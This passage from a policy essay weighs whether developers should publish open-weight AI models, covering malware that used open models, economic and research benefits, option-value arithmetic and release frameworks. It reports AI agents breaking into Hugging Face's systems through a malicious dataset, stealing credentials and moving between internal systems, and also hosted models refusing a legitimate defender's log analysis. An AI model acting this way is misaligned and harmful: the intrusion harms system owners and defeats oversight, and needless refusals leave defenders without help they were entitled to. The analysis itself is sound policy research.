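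The evidence on malware is more limited. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported on LAMEHUG, malware that used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for collecting files from infected computers. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so a host could have cut off its access, which would not have been possible if the attackers had run a copy on their own machines. A month later the security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, ransomware that used the smaller gpt-oss model. Researchers at New York University then said it was their own laboratory prototype. It showed that such malware was feasible within weeks of the model's release, but it was not a case of criminal use.

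Many of the most detailed accounts of AI-assisted hacking concern closed models, including Anthropic's reports on criminals and spies who used Claude. Developers can monitor how people use closed models but not what they do with private copies of open ones, so these accounts are not evidence that attackers prefer closed models. Investigators may also recover malware from a victim's computer without learning which model helped to write it. The small number of confirmed hacking cases involving open models could therefore reflect either little misuse or a lot of untraced misuse. Abusive images are more likely to be noticed, because they circulate and the people in them can complain.

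### The ratchet objection

A regulator that compares each release only with what is already available can approve a series of releases whose total added risk nobody would have accepted at the start. Suppose it allows any release that raises expected harm by no more than 15 per cent, and each new model raises it by 10 per cent. Every release passes, but after eight of them expected harm has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). The baseline for comparison only rises, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models.

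The decision on gpt-oss shows how risk could build up across releases without any developer acting in bad faith. OpenAI compared its model with other open models, including ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and found a small difference. The next developer could then add gpt-oss to its own baseline. No company would be responsible for the total added risk, even if each one accurately reported how much its own release added.

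Defenders of the usual comparison argue that refusing the ninth release does not remove the first eight, so a developer that refuses gives up the benefits of its model and prevents only the last small increase in risk. If the true increase is close to zero, refusing achieves almost nothing. This argument is right about a single decision, but it is less convincing as a policy for a whole industry, because decisions that look negligible one at a time together produce the total risk.

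One proposed remedy is to compare every new model with what people could do on a fixed date, such as January 2025, as well as with current alternatives. Kapoor and colleagues leave room for this by allowing baselines other than the status quo, including hypothetical ones. A fixed baseline would reveal a gradual rise in risk, but it could also lead assessors to blame the latest developer for risks that others created. It also requires tests that remain useful for years, and models already score close to experts on some tests.

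Another remedy is a ceiling that does not depend on what competitors have done. Many large developers have written policies under which a model that crosses a set level of ability must have stronger safeguards, be limited to verified users, or stay unreleased. Such a rule stops the ratchet if companies keep to it. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes these policies as largely untested and not certain to hold under competitive pressure. A developer must also be able to tell when its model has reached the ceiling, and the tests are better at detecting signs of danger than at ruling danger out.

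An assessor can also estimate how much sooner a release makes the danger arrive. If another company would publish an equally capable model in four months, the harm added by releasing today is roughly what attackers could do in those four months. This method is more realistic than treating the danger as either wholly new or inevitable, but it is easy to abuse. Every developer can claim that a rival is about to publish, and the claim comes true if they all act on it. When GLM-5.3 came out, the other open models in Anthropic's harder test still scored zero, so an equivalent release was not obviously close.

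Even if the total will rise whatever any one developer does, as some people think, slowing the spread of dangerous models would still lengthen the defenders' head start. An article in Lawfare calls keeping these models away from bad actors an unwinnable battle, and urges governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It recommends improving the security of government and private systems instead of imposing export bans and mandatory guardrails. Better security is worth having whatever one thinks of open release.

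A developer can report both kinds of comparison. Comparing its model with current alternatives shows how much releasing it would change the risk, while a fixed baseline shows how much all releases together have changed the risk and therefore how much protection the public now needs. For GLM-5.3, the developer would publish the model's results beside those of the best open model of the previous month and the best of January 2025, with all three tested on the same tasks and with their safeguards removed.

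## Which benefits depend on publication

A benefit of publishing weights counts in favour of publication only if people could not get it through hosted or vetted access, which the developer can later withdraw. There is little measured evidence of the benefits. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of how open-weight models affect the economy, and inferred the likely gains from research on open-source software and open science.

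### Lower cost and competition

The best estimate of possible savings comes from Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Nagle writes in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* that closed models accounted for about 80% of use and 96% of revenue, although they cost six times as much on average as competing open ones. Open models had about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run, according to MIT Sloan. Nagle and Yue calculated that customers could save about $25 billion a year by switching wherever an open model offered better value.

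Customers could have saved this money in 2025 but mostly did not. The estimate also relies on measured performance, which may leave out things customers care about, such as reliability or the work of switching suppliers.

Many OpenRouter customers have switched since then. The investor Tom Tunguz found that by June 2026, open-weight models handled 69.1% of the traffic that he could classify as open or closed. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) cites a report that Chinese open-weight models alone rose from 4.5% of business use on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% in the summer of 2026. OpenRouter makes it easy to change models, so the shift is probably smaller elsewhere. Price may not be the main cause of the shift. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter, compared different models and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use.

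Customers do not need to hold the weights to get these savings. Someone who uses an open-weight model through OpenRouter sends requests to another company's server, as they would with a closed model. Publication lowers the price because any company can host the model and undercut the others. It also helps new companies build products. Gail Slater, the US Justice Department's antitrust chief, said in Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025) that this "removes a significant barrier to entry".

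A developer could create some of this rivalry without publishing its weights, by licensing them to several cloud companies. But it would choose its competitors, and it could end their licences if prices fell too far, unless a regulator ordered it to keep licensing.

Cheap open models do not benefit everyone equally. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested models in European languages and found that the seven open-weight models tended to do worse in languages with smaller economies behind them, though the pattern was statistically significant for only two. The two commercial systems showed no consistent trend. Speakers of a small language can fine-tune an open model to work better in that language, but until someone does, a closed model may serve them better.

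### Independent research

The strongest measured evidence for publication concerns its benefits to research. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight open model families. It found that 258 of them needed access to the weights, and compared these with 137 papers that used closed models.

They sorted the ways researchers used models into eight types. Five were possible only with the weights: continuing a model's general training, compressing it, combining it with other models, modifying it in other ways, and measuring how it runs on particular hardware. Fine-tuning a model and examining its internal workings also mostly needed the weights, because developers of closed models offered only limited versions of both. Prompting, which means giving a model inputs and studying its outputs, did not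 need the weights, and it was almost the only thing researchers did with closed models.

Miller and colleagues looked for papers that used weights, so their study is good evidence of the kinds of research that weights allow, but not of how much science would be lost without them. They also acknowledge that developers could offer researchers much more through hosted services. Shevlane's proposal that developers run researchers' analysis programs for them would cover some of the work on models' internals. But companies have little reason to build such services, which might expose trade secrets. Companies also retire old models, and then nobody can repeat experiments that used them.

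Hosted research also needs the developer's permission. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers because the weights were public, and Z.ai had no say in the method or the conclusions. A developer could give the weights to vetted researchers instead, but it might be slow to approve its critics.

Much of this benefit comes from models that are not very dangerous. Most of the models that Miller and colleagues studied had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on one or a few specialised processors. GPT-2, which is smaller still, accounted for 49 of the 258 papers. A developer can therefore support much research by publishing small models while keeping its most capable one private. Small models don't help researchers who need to know whether a safeguard still works in a very large one.

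### Private and local use

Many organisations hold information that they cannot or do not want to send to an AI company. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan and Hatgis-Kessell, 2026) estimates that today's models could greatly speed up at least half of work tasks in 47% of occupations. Beyond the basic limits of chatbots, it identifies privacy and closed company systems as the main obstacles to saving more time. Its figures come from simulations, and it does not test whether local models would remove these obstacles. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that start-ups and developers wanted to run models on their own premises with full control of their data.

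A hospital or bank can use a model without its weights being published. The developer could license a private copy to the customer, or run the model on servers reserved for that customer under a strict contract. Each private copy could leak, as LLaMA did in 2023, but a few hundred known customers are easier to supervise than everyone who could download published weights.

Individuals have fewer alternatives. Someone with an embarrassing illness, or a journalist investigating an authoritarian government, cannot negotiate a private contract with an AI company, and an identity check would compromise their privacy. They need a model they can download anonymously and run on their own hardware, which in practice means a fairly small one.

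### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-known example of an open-weight model helping a defender comes from the attack on Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents between 9 and 13 July 2026. At the time, Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved between several internal systems over a weekend.

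The investigators wanted AI models to help them analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions, which meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried models that ran on other companies' servers, but the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

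Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The company used it to reconstruct the attack in hours, and said such work usually takes days. Neither the intruder's data nor the credentials in it left the company. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, but the refusals did happen.

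The case is solid evidence that a hosted model's safeguards can obstruct a legitimate defender during an emergency and that an open-weight model can fill the gap, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* mentions a similar experience on the writer's own team but gives few details. A single case also can't establish whether open models help defenders more than attackers, since nobody counted the attackers using GLM-5.2 that week.

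The benefit of that release is also smaller than it looks, because Hugging Face could have tried an older open-weight model instead of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published only in mid-June. An older model might have been slower or less accurate, but it would still have run on Hugging Face's own servers.

Vetted access might have worked too. OpenAI already had a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives approved defenders more capable models and places stricter controls on the more powerful ones. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to reach smaller providers of critical infrastructure through intermediaries. An approved team could have sent the log to a model that accepted such work, but in this case that would have meant sending evidence and stolen credentials to the company whose agents had carried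 out the attack.

Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to choose a capable model, check it and have it ready on their own servers before an attack. A company could follow that advice with a licensed private copy, but volunteers who maintain free software would probably need published weights.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

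On 24 July, eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, a group of technology companies published an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* attributes the campaign to the debut of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese open-weight model, while the Trump administration was considering action against such models. The letter started with 25 signatories, and Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft put the number at more than 270 on 3 August.

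The signatories argue that open weights give more people access to AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They admit that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many teams working with open models can find and repair more flaws. They also warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure, which could break down or be misused without outsiders noticing.

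Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He agreed with the signatories about access and customer control, and about competition for at least some uses. He also agreed that governments should use targeted measures to deal with improper distillation (training one model on another's answers).

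He attributed to the letter the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He rejected both, and thought the opposite at least as likely in each case. The signatories did not write "necessarily", and they said only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. Still, their case against restrictions is much weaker if wide access mainly helps attackers.

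In practice, Amodei and the signatories disagree about when to look for evidence. Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (the last being risks that a model acts against its users' or developers' intentions). The signatories prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. A company that hosts its model can respond quite well to demonstrated harm, but if the weights are public, thousands of people may have copied them before any harm is demonstrated.

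Both sides have money at stake. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they sell closed models. This suggests that a company's business model does not fully predict its position, though signing a letter is easy.

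### Brockman's window for defenders

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took a position between these two in *The Defender’s Window*, a 16 August post on his personal blog. He wrote that earlier in the year OpenAI had begun releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that other companies had since published open-weight models only a few months behind. He expected the next open-weight model to make the threat significantly worse. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* identifies that model as GLM-5.3.

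Brockman nevertheless thinks AI may come to favour defenders, because models can write more secure code and help prove mathematically that software is safe. As a small example, he said that GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available hosted model, found 13 security issues on his own website in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. Many were probably harmless on their own, but the example shows that ordinary defensive work can be done without published weights. For investigations like Hugging Face's, he advised companies to apply for vetted access before they need it.

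In a CNBC interview the next day, Brockman said that defenders "have an upper hand" because they can find flaws first and fix them, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says Hugging Face Incident Was A Window*. This is true only while defenders have better tools or start earlier. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* was more cautious, calling the advantage "potentially temporary". OpenAI sells the hosted tools that Brockman recommends, though he also told readers to consider competitors' products.

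### Why software and biology may differ

A software company can search its own code for flaws before an attacker does, and send one fix to millions of computers at almost no cost. So if both sides get the same model on the same day, defenders have a reasonable chance of benefiting more than attackers in the long run.

Defenders may still lose in the short run because an attacker has to succeed only once, which CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) describes as a long-standing advantage. Repairs also require staff, and OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that the company needed more than 250 people for one recent effort to find and fix its own flaws. A small hospital with old equipment has no such team, and some of its devices may no longer receive updates.

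Biological defences take much longer. If a model helped someone make a new virus, defenders would have to identify the virus, then develop, test and manufacture a vaccine or drug and get it to billions of people. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. His concern is about future models, and he says testing should settle whether it is justified.

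Vetted access also suits biology better than software. Almost everyone who runs software is a defender, including volunteers whom no company has heard of, so any list of approved users will leave many out. Far fewer organisations can develop and manufacture a vaccine, and governments already know most of them, so a developer could give them a powerful biological model without releasing it to everyone.

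Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that a small AI-assisted bioterror attack would probably come before a much deadlier one and provoke governments into banning dangerous open models. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median death toll of the non-state attacks Wikipedia lists is zero. AI would presumably make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. The post concedes that attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

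The permanence of a release also weakens this argument. A ban after the first attack would stop new releases, but the attacker's model would already be public, along with any stronger ones published before the ban. Waiting for a warning is much safer with hosted models, because a government can order a company to switch them off.

### Limits on power and the right to keep a copy

Supporters of open weights also hope to stop a few companies or governments from controlling a technology that everyone needs. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says preventing a concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). But Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should not openly release some highly capable models, at least at first, and should look for other ways to share their benefits.

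The evidence that publication spreads power is mostly indirect, such as the lower prices and growing use of open models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that open models currently put pressure mainly on the sale of models. Large companies have other sources of power and can still profit from their private data, distribution and customer relationships. People who download a model also depend on someone else to train the next one, and RedMonk found that, with rare exceptions, the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 came from China.

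Publication does even less to restrain a powerful state. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI and use it for military dominance or repression. He points out that such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret, whether or not other models were open.

The strongest case for permanent access to a model starts from the fact that a host can end hosted access. Astral Codex Ten argues that an AI can truly be the user's property only if its weights are open, and compares the choice to one between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". A hosted customer may have a fair contract with a decent company, but the company can change its rules, go bankrupt or receive a government order, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5. Someone with a copy of the weights does not have to trust the company's future owners or the country's future leaders.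 If AI becomes as necessary to work and speech as writing is now, a right to use it that no one can revoke could be very valuable.

But no one can revoke a dangerous user's copy either. The developer cannot let the journalist keep the file while revoking the copy of someone planning an attack, because it does not know which user is which and controls neither copy. The people who bear the risk may never have used the model or agreed to its release.

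Whether users' need for permanent access justifies publishing a model depends on what the model can do. If it can draft letters and summarise documents but gives little help to attackers, permanent access does society almost no harm, and the case for publishing it is strong. If it could help someone start a pandemic, a user's freedom from an unreliable supplier would not justify giving everyone a copy. Most people who want independence need only a model that is good enough for their work and that nobody can switch off. An older or smaller model can often meet both needs.

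## Deciding on a step that cannot be undone

Whether a developer should publish a model depends on what the model can do, which the developer seldom knows for certain by the planned release date. More testing would help, but the results can change the decision only if the developer waits for them. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value such a wait, while studying projects that would permanently destroy forests and other natural places.

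### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, developed the idea. Henry's example was a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who is unsure how much a forest is worth might use its expected value. Henry proved that this shortcut leads to too many irreversible decisions, even when the planner is not averse to risk. It ignores that clearing the forest is permanent, while sparing it leaves the planner free to build the road after learning more.

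OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a book on cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example of a choice between keeping a forest and clearing it for farming. Keeping it is worth 320 if the forest turns out to be very valuable and 60 if it does not. Clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. An owner who waits to find out can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, while an owner who commits today has to choose one course for both.

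Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set out the idea in a model with two periods. Let A be the second-period payoff from acting and N the payoff from not acting, both uncertain at the start. Then:

Option value = E[max(A, N)] − max(E[A], E[N])

E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by probability. In the first term, the decision-maker learns the outcome and then takes the better course. In the second, they must choose before learning anything, so they take the course that looks better on average. The difference cannot be negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore what they learn. It is zero if nothing they could learn would change their choice, and in that case delaying to learn more wastes time.

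Fisher also showed that this formula is equivalent to one economists use for business investments. A firm that can postpone building a factory is much like someone with an option to buy a share at a fixed price, who can wait to see what the share is worth and let the option lapse.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains that option value corrects analyses that ignore the chance to learn. An analyst who has compared acting now with waiting to learn more before choosing has already counted that value, and it is an easy mistake to add it again as a separate benefit of caution.

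### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a model brings 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 5% chance the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it causes harm H in the second period. Publishing now therefore has an expected value of 20 − 0.05H.

The developer could instead keep the model private for one period and run a test that reveals for certain whether it is dangerous. By waiting, the developer forgoes the first 10 units of benefit. In the second period, the developer publishes the model only if the test shows it is safe. The probability of that is 0.95, so waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5.

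If H is 300, publishing now is worth 20 − 15 = 5 and waiting is worth 9.5, so the developer should wait even though publishing now has a positive expected value. An analyst who compared publishing now only with never publishing, which is worth 0, would recommend publishing. Whenever H is between 210 and 400, publishing now has a positive expected value but waiting is worth more. Below 210, publishing now is better than waiting, and above 400 it is worse than never publishing.

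At H = 300, Fisher's formula gives an option value of 9.5. Without a test, publishing in the second period would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the developer would plan not to publish, which is worth 0. With the test, the second period is worth 9.5. The OECD prefers to measure the gain over the best choice available today, which is publishing now and is worth 5. On that definition, the option value is 4.5. Both definitions lead to the same decision.

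If H is only 100, publishing now is worth 15 and is clearly better than waiting, even though the release is just as permanent. Irreversibility reduces an action's net benefit but does not by itself rule the action out, a point Fisher and Hanemann quote from Arrow and Fisher's original paper.

The result also depends on how good the test is. Suppose it catches only 60% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. After waiting, the developer has a 95% chance of publishing a safe model and a 2% chance (0.05 × 0.4) of publishing a dangerous one that passed. Waiting is now worth 9.5 + 0.02 × (10 − 300) = 3.7, less than the 5 from publishing immediately. At this level of harm, the test would have to catch about 69% of dangerous models to justify a period's delay. If H were above about 343, even the 60% test would justify waiting.

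Suppose there is an 80% chance that another developer will publish an equivalent model in the second period, whatever this developer does, and that it would be dangerous in the same cases. Then this developer's decision affects only 20% of that period's expected benefit and harm. Publishing now is worth 10 + 0.2 × (10 − 15) = 9, and waiting is worth 0.2 × 9.5 = 1.9. Publishing now is the better choice whenever the chance of an equivalent model exceeds about 31%.

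A developer that offers hosted access during the test can keep some of the first period's benefit. If hosting provides 6 of the 10 units and the developer can stop it before any harm occurs, waiting is worth 6 + 9.5 = 15.5. Waiting is then better whenever H exceeds 90, compared with 210 before. A shorter test also makes waiting more valuable. If the test takes a quarter of a period, the developer loses only 2.5 units by waiting, and a safe model then provides 17.5, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 17.5, or about 16.6.

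| Situation | Publish now | Wait for the test | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 100, perfect test | 15 | 9.5 | Publish |
| H = 300, perfect test | 5 | 9.5 | Wait |
| H = 300, test catches 60% | 5 | 3.7 | Publish |
| H = 300, 80% chance of an equivalent model | 9 | 1.9 | Publish |
| H = 300, hosted access during a perfect test | 5 | 15.5 | Wait |
| H = 300, perfect test lasting a quarter of a period | 5 | 16.6 | Wait |

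Option value can matter less than the basic estimates of benefit and harm. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but affected the decision much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Similarly, an AI developer that is badly wrong about H will probably make the wrong decision, however carefully it estimates the value of waiting.

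### Learning by publishing

The example assumes that the developer can learn about the danger without publishing the model. Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann note that oil companies off the coast of California may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. If there is no other way to find out, uncertainty strengthens the case for some drilling.

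A supporter of open release can similarly argue that thousands of outsiders will try things that no company's testers would think of, and may find flaws, defences and valuable uses. NTIA relied partly on this reasoning in 2024, when it warned in its *Recommendations* that banning the release of some or all of the more capable open models would limit the gathering of evidence about them.

Fisher and Hanemann suggest asking whether acting is the only way to get the information, and how much action it takes. A developer can learn much about what its model can do by training it for harmful tasks in private, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or by giving vetted researchers access. It is much harder to learn in private how many criminals would bother to run the model, or what volunteers would build with it. Publishing a smaller model may provide some of this information, much as one well can reveal an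 oil field.

Evidence from a full release also comes too late for the developer to correct a mistake in that release. It can still help people build defences and influence the next release.

### When any one developer can publish

Several companies may have models of similar ability, and each can publish without asking the others. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group can take an action alone, the group will take it too often, because only one member has to overestimate its value.

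Suppose that ten developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish. Each judges the danger honestly but has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%.

Developers' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since they use many of the same tests and read the same research. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of publication would be only 10%, but all ten would then publish. The true chance probably lies between 10% and the figure for fully independent mistakes.

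Özcan and colleagues describe a real case that resembles the unilateralist's curse. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests of ability. The case shows that one company's caution has little effect if another company with a similar model judges the danger differently or does not look for it. It does not establish that DeepSeek made a mistake, because the general tests do not measure the risk that worried Anthropic.

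The curse also makes it harder for careful developers to justify waiting. If each of the other nine developers has an independent 10% chance of publishing an equivalent model in the second period, the chance that at least one will is 61%. That is well above the 31% at which publishing becomes better than waiting in the worked example. A developer could therefore publish a model it considers dangerous because it expects someone else to make a mistake, even if all the others would have held back.

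Requiring a second opinion would help. If a developer could publish only when at least one of the other nine also favoured release, the chance of publication in the example would fall from 65% to 26%. Developers would need to share their test results with competitors, which they may not want to do, and competition authorities might object if developers agreed among themselves what to sell. An independent evaluator could provide the second opinion instead.

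Requiring too many second opinions would create the opposite problem. If ten authorities all had to approve a safe model, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing it, they would block it about 65% of the time. The public would lose the benefits of many safe models. Still, the authorities could approve a blocked model later, whereas nobody could withdraw a dangerous one that a single developer had published.

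### Delay, entrenched power and extreme harm

Waiting can also cause harm that a developer may not be able to reverse. The OECD points out that governments that wait for better climate science avoid spending money they cannot recover, but the planet warms in the meantime and some of the damage may be permanent. Similarly, if an open-weight model would help hospitals repair their software, attackers could break into some of those hospitals while its developer runs more tests, and publishing the model later would not undo the harm. A developer can always learn more from another test, but each test has to be worth the benefits lost during the delay, so option value does not justify postponing a release indefinitely.

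Withholding models could also entrench power. If one company or government keeps the most capable models to itself for long enough, it may gain so much money and influence that nobody can challenge it, even if it publishes the models later. On this view, publishing now also preserves an option, that of a society in which many people control advanced AI. In the worked example, suppose that waiting carries a 2% chance of entrenching power, which would be a loss of 300 units. This reduces the value of waiting by 6 units to 3.5, which is less than the value of publishing.

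This objection is strong against a permanent policy of withholding the best models, but weaker against a pause of a few weeks, which is unlikely to decide who holds power for decades. There is also little direct evidence for its assumption that publishing a particular model would spread power. Özcan and colleagues accept that a strict safety policy might eventually leave most of the world without access to some models, but they think this may be the safest course, especially if governments and experts in many countries agree on it. Even with such agreement, somebody would control the models, so people worried about entrenched power would want strong limits on whoever that was.

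A different problem arises when the possible harm is enormous and nobody knows how likely it is. Suppose H is one million. Publishing now has a positive expected value only if the chance of danger is below 1 in 50,000, which no current test could establish. Even if the developer waits for a test, the chance of danger still matters unless the test is almost perfect. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 and the test misses 40% of dangerous models, publishing after the test would be worth about −30. Never publishing would then be the best option, but that result would depend on a probability that someone had largely guessed.

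Some people favor a precautionary principle, which holds that society should guard against severe, irreversible harm without waiting for proof. Applied strictly, the principle can forbid both publishing and withholding, because one can describe a possible catastrophe from either. It is more useful if it requires a plausible account of how the harm would happen and applies the same standard to both choices.

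A developer can also check whether its decision depends on the exact chance of danger. In the original example, with H at 300 and a perfect test, waiting is better if that chance is above about 3.4%. Experts whose estimates range from 5% to 20% could therefore agree to wait without agreeing on the probability. If their estimates ranged from 1% to 5%, they would have to resolve their disagreement or choose which mistake they would rather risk.

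Experts who accept many of the same facts can still disagree in this way. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biology, by the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both organisations found that AI systems could not yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. But the National Academies concentrated on specialised biological design tools and saw less urgency, while RAND warned that general language models were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. A developer that read only one of these reports might make a very different decision from one that read only the other.

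### Four rules for deciding

Because of these problems, developers are unlikely to reach consistent decisions if each relies on its own calculation. Researchers, companies and the US government have proposed or adopted more general rules. The rules differ most in who has to provide evidence and what happens when there isn't enough.

| Rule | Who has to show what | Result if the evidence is unclear | Status |
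|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered release, proposed by Özcan and colleagues | The developer shows that openness is safe enough | Limit access or withhold the model | Proposal from July 2025, not law |
| Three zones, proposed by Concordia AI and Z.ai | The developer shows that even altered copies would pose an acceptable risk | Hold the release, or widen access in steps | Voluntary guidance |
| NTIA's recommendation | The government shows that added risk substantially outweighs added benefit | Allow publication and keep monitoring | Advice from 2024 |
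| US review before release | Nobody has to show anything for open-weight models | Allow publication | Voluntary; still unpublished in mid-August 2026 |

Özcan and colleagues want developers to release models only as openly as they can show is safe. They think full publication may remain appropriate for most current models. A more dangerous model with clear scientific value could go only to credentialed researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved researchers. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled environment where they work with the model without receiving its weights. If none of these options were safe, the developer would keep the model private.

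The proposal does not define numbered tiers or how dangerous a model must be to move from one to the next. The team expects government AI safety institutes to develop those thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology. Until they do, two developers could both follow the proposal and make opposite decisions about similar models, so it offers little protection against the unilateralist's curse. The options also differ in reversibility, since a developer can close a sandbox but cannot recall weights it has sent to researchers.

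The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, applies only to open models near the frontier of dangerous abilities and sorts them into three zones by risk. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after people have removed the model's safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further protection, such as staged release, vetted access, or hosting the model while the developer evaluates the weights for publication. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

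A developer chooses a zone by considering what the model could help people do, who might misuse it, where and how people might run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together create more risk than society can absorb. The same model could be too dangerous today but acceptable in two years, once people have fixed more software vulnerabilities or companies screen more orders of genetic material.

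The two organisations argue that thresholds should be lower for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because publication gives the model to ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-funded groups all at once. The developer therefore has to assess the most dangerous version that a well-funded group could make from the weights. It should also repeat the relevant tests after any major change, such as giving the model new tools.

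Such a rule fits the logic of option value well, because the yellow zone lets people use a model while its developer learns more. But the final choice of zone is a "holistic judgment", which leaves a developer a lot of freedom to reach the answer it wants. Z.ai also has a commercial interest in the result. The framework presents the company's release of GLM-5.3 as a good example of a staged release, but later testers found that the published model's safeguards did little to stop attacks. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, its developer can only help others prepare for the harm.

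NTIA said the US government should have to justify any restriction. In 2024, it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate at the time or that they never would be. It proposed that officials collect evidence on each type of risk, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model's added risk substantially outweighed its added benefit. Their options would include banning publication of certain weights and preventing harm in other ways, such as restricting dangerous physical materials.

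NTIA wanted to keep the option of restricting some future models. That option becomes less valuable each time someone publishes a capable model, and NTIA noted that restrictions work best before a capability appears in an open-weight model. It called the open-weight lag the "policymaking runway" and wanted officials to track it. CAISI estimated in September 2026 that the lag for hacking was about four months, which would give officials little time to notice a danger, agree on a rule and bring it into force. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

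The recommendation was never binding. Its definition of the relevant models came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The government does some of the first step, since CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but only after anyone could download them.

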